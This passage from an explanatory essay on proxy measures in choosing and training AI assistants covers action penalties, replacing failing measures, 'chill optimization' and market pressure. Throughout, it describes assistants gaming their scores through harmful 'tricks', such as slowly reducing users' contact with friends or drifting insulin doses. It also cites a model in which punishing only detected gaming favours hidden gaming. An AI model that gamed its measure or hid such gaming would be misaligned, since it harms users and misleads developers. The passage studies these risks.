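| Chatbot replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The penalty turned large losses into gains in all five tasks. But the researchers chose the best penalty strength for each task by looking at the target. A developer who cannot measure happiness reliably would have to guess the strength.

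The penalty can also miss harm if it applies only to individual actions, because small departures can add up. Today's chatbot training usually limits how far each reply departs from the original model's. In the glucose task, a system stayed close to trusted behaviour at every step, giving only slightly less insulin each time, but patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise unusual situations as well as unusual actions. An assistant could cause similar harm by mentioning a user's friends slightly less often each evening. To notice this, a developer would have to track how the user's life changed over months.

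*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a simpler version for choosing between finished replies. It lowers the score of any reply that looks unlike the model's usual ones. Both methods also discourage unusual behaviour that would benefit people, so the contest is less likely to find an assistant much better than the trusted one.

### Replacing the measure when it fails

A measure may work well for a while and fail later, so a developer could keep replacing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggested a way to do this in their model of incomplete scores. At each stage, the machine's score covers two features of the world, one where extra resources do the most good and one where they do the least. The machine moves resources from the second to the first, leaves everything else unchanged, and then receives a new score covering another pair. Under their assumptions, repeating this process eventually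 leads to the best possible state.

Neth objects that the designers would have to measure every feature and know how much each contributes to overall value. If they could do that, they would have little need for a proxy. He also points out that using several measures doesn't help with something that none of them can detect.

He finds a less ambitious strategy more plausible and calls it "chill optimization". The designers use the best measure they have, stop when things start to get worse, build a better measure and start again. They only need to know whether the target is rising or falling. This limits the damage, though it won't necessarily lead to the best outcome.

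Neth's main objection is that even the direction can be hard to know. The harm may be in something nobody measures, or it may appear late. If a developer releases a new version every month and loneliness takes six months to show, it will release five more versions before anyone sees the problem. People may also become less happy for unrelated reasons, so the developer could stop a contest that was helping them. An institution may have legal or organisational reasons to continue even after it knows the measure is failing.

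A randomly chosen comparison group can account for unrelated causes, but it can't make slow harm appear sooner. The objection has less force against a lottery or Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, because neither requires anyone to observe the target. But the lottery needs some basis for judging beforehand that tricks are rare, and the stopping rule needs some basis for judging that the angle is small.

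When the developer discovers a trick, changing the measure so that the trick no longer raises an assistant's score may be better than punishing assistants caught using it. Punishing only detected gaming can favour hidden gaming, according to a mathematical model in *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026). Removing the reward for gaming does not by itself favour hiding.

### When rivals select harder

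A company that selects less strictly may look worse than its rivals. In the contest with ten harmful tricksters, a company that keeps the top scorer can advertise a score of about 7.2. One that draws from the top 100 can advertise about 2.8 on average. Customers who compare scores will choose the first company, although its assistant lowers their happiness by 0.9 and the second company's raises it by 0.9.

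The market can also undo individual companies' efforts to limit the score's influence. Suppose 100 companies each choose an assistant by this lottery. About ten of them will release a trickster, and if most customers then choose the assistant with the highest score, one of those ten will almost certainly win the most customers.

Companies do limit optimisation when they can see the benefit. They routinely use a penalty in training to keep chatbots close to their original behaviour, and Laidlaw and colleagues note that without such limits training eventually produces nonsense. Customers would notice nonsense at once, but they are much less likely to notice that they see their friends less often, so companies have less reason to prevent that.

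Organisations can adopt weaker selection most easily if they have to deal with later harm or if they set the rules for everyone. A health service that buys assistants for its patients will have to treat anyone the assistants harm, so it could divide the contract among all those that pass a trial. A leaderboard could list the models that meet a standard instead of giving an exact ranking. Medicare's patient survey affects only a small part of hospitals' payments, and because the rule covers all participating hospitals, none loses out to a rival whose payments depend more on the survey.

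The organiser would also have to control how companies choose their entries before the contest. If a company can test many versions privately, as Meta did before it launched Llama 4, and enter only the one with the highest score, a lottery will choose among systems already selected by their scores.
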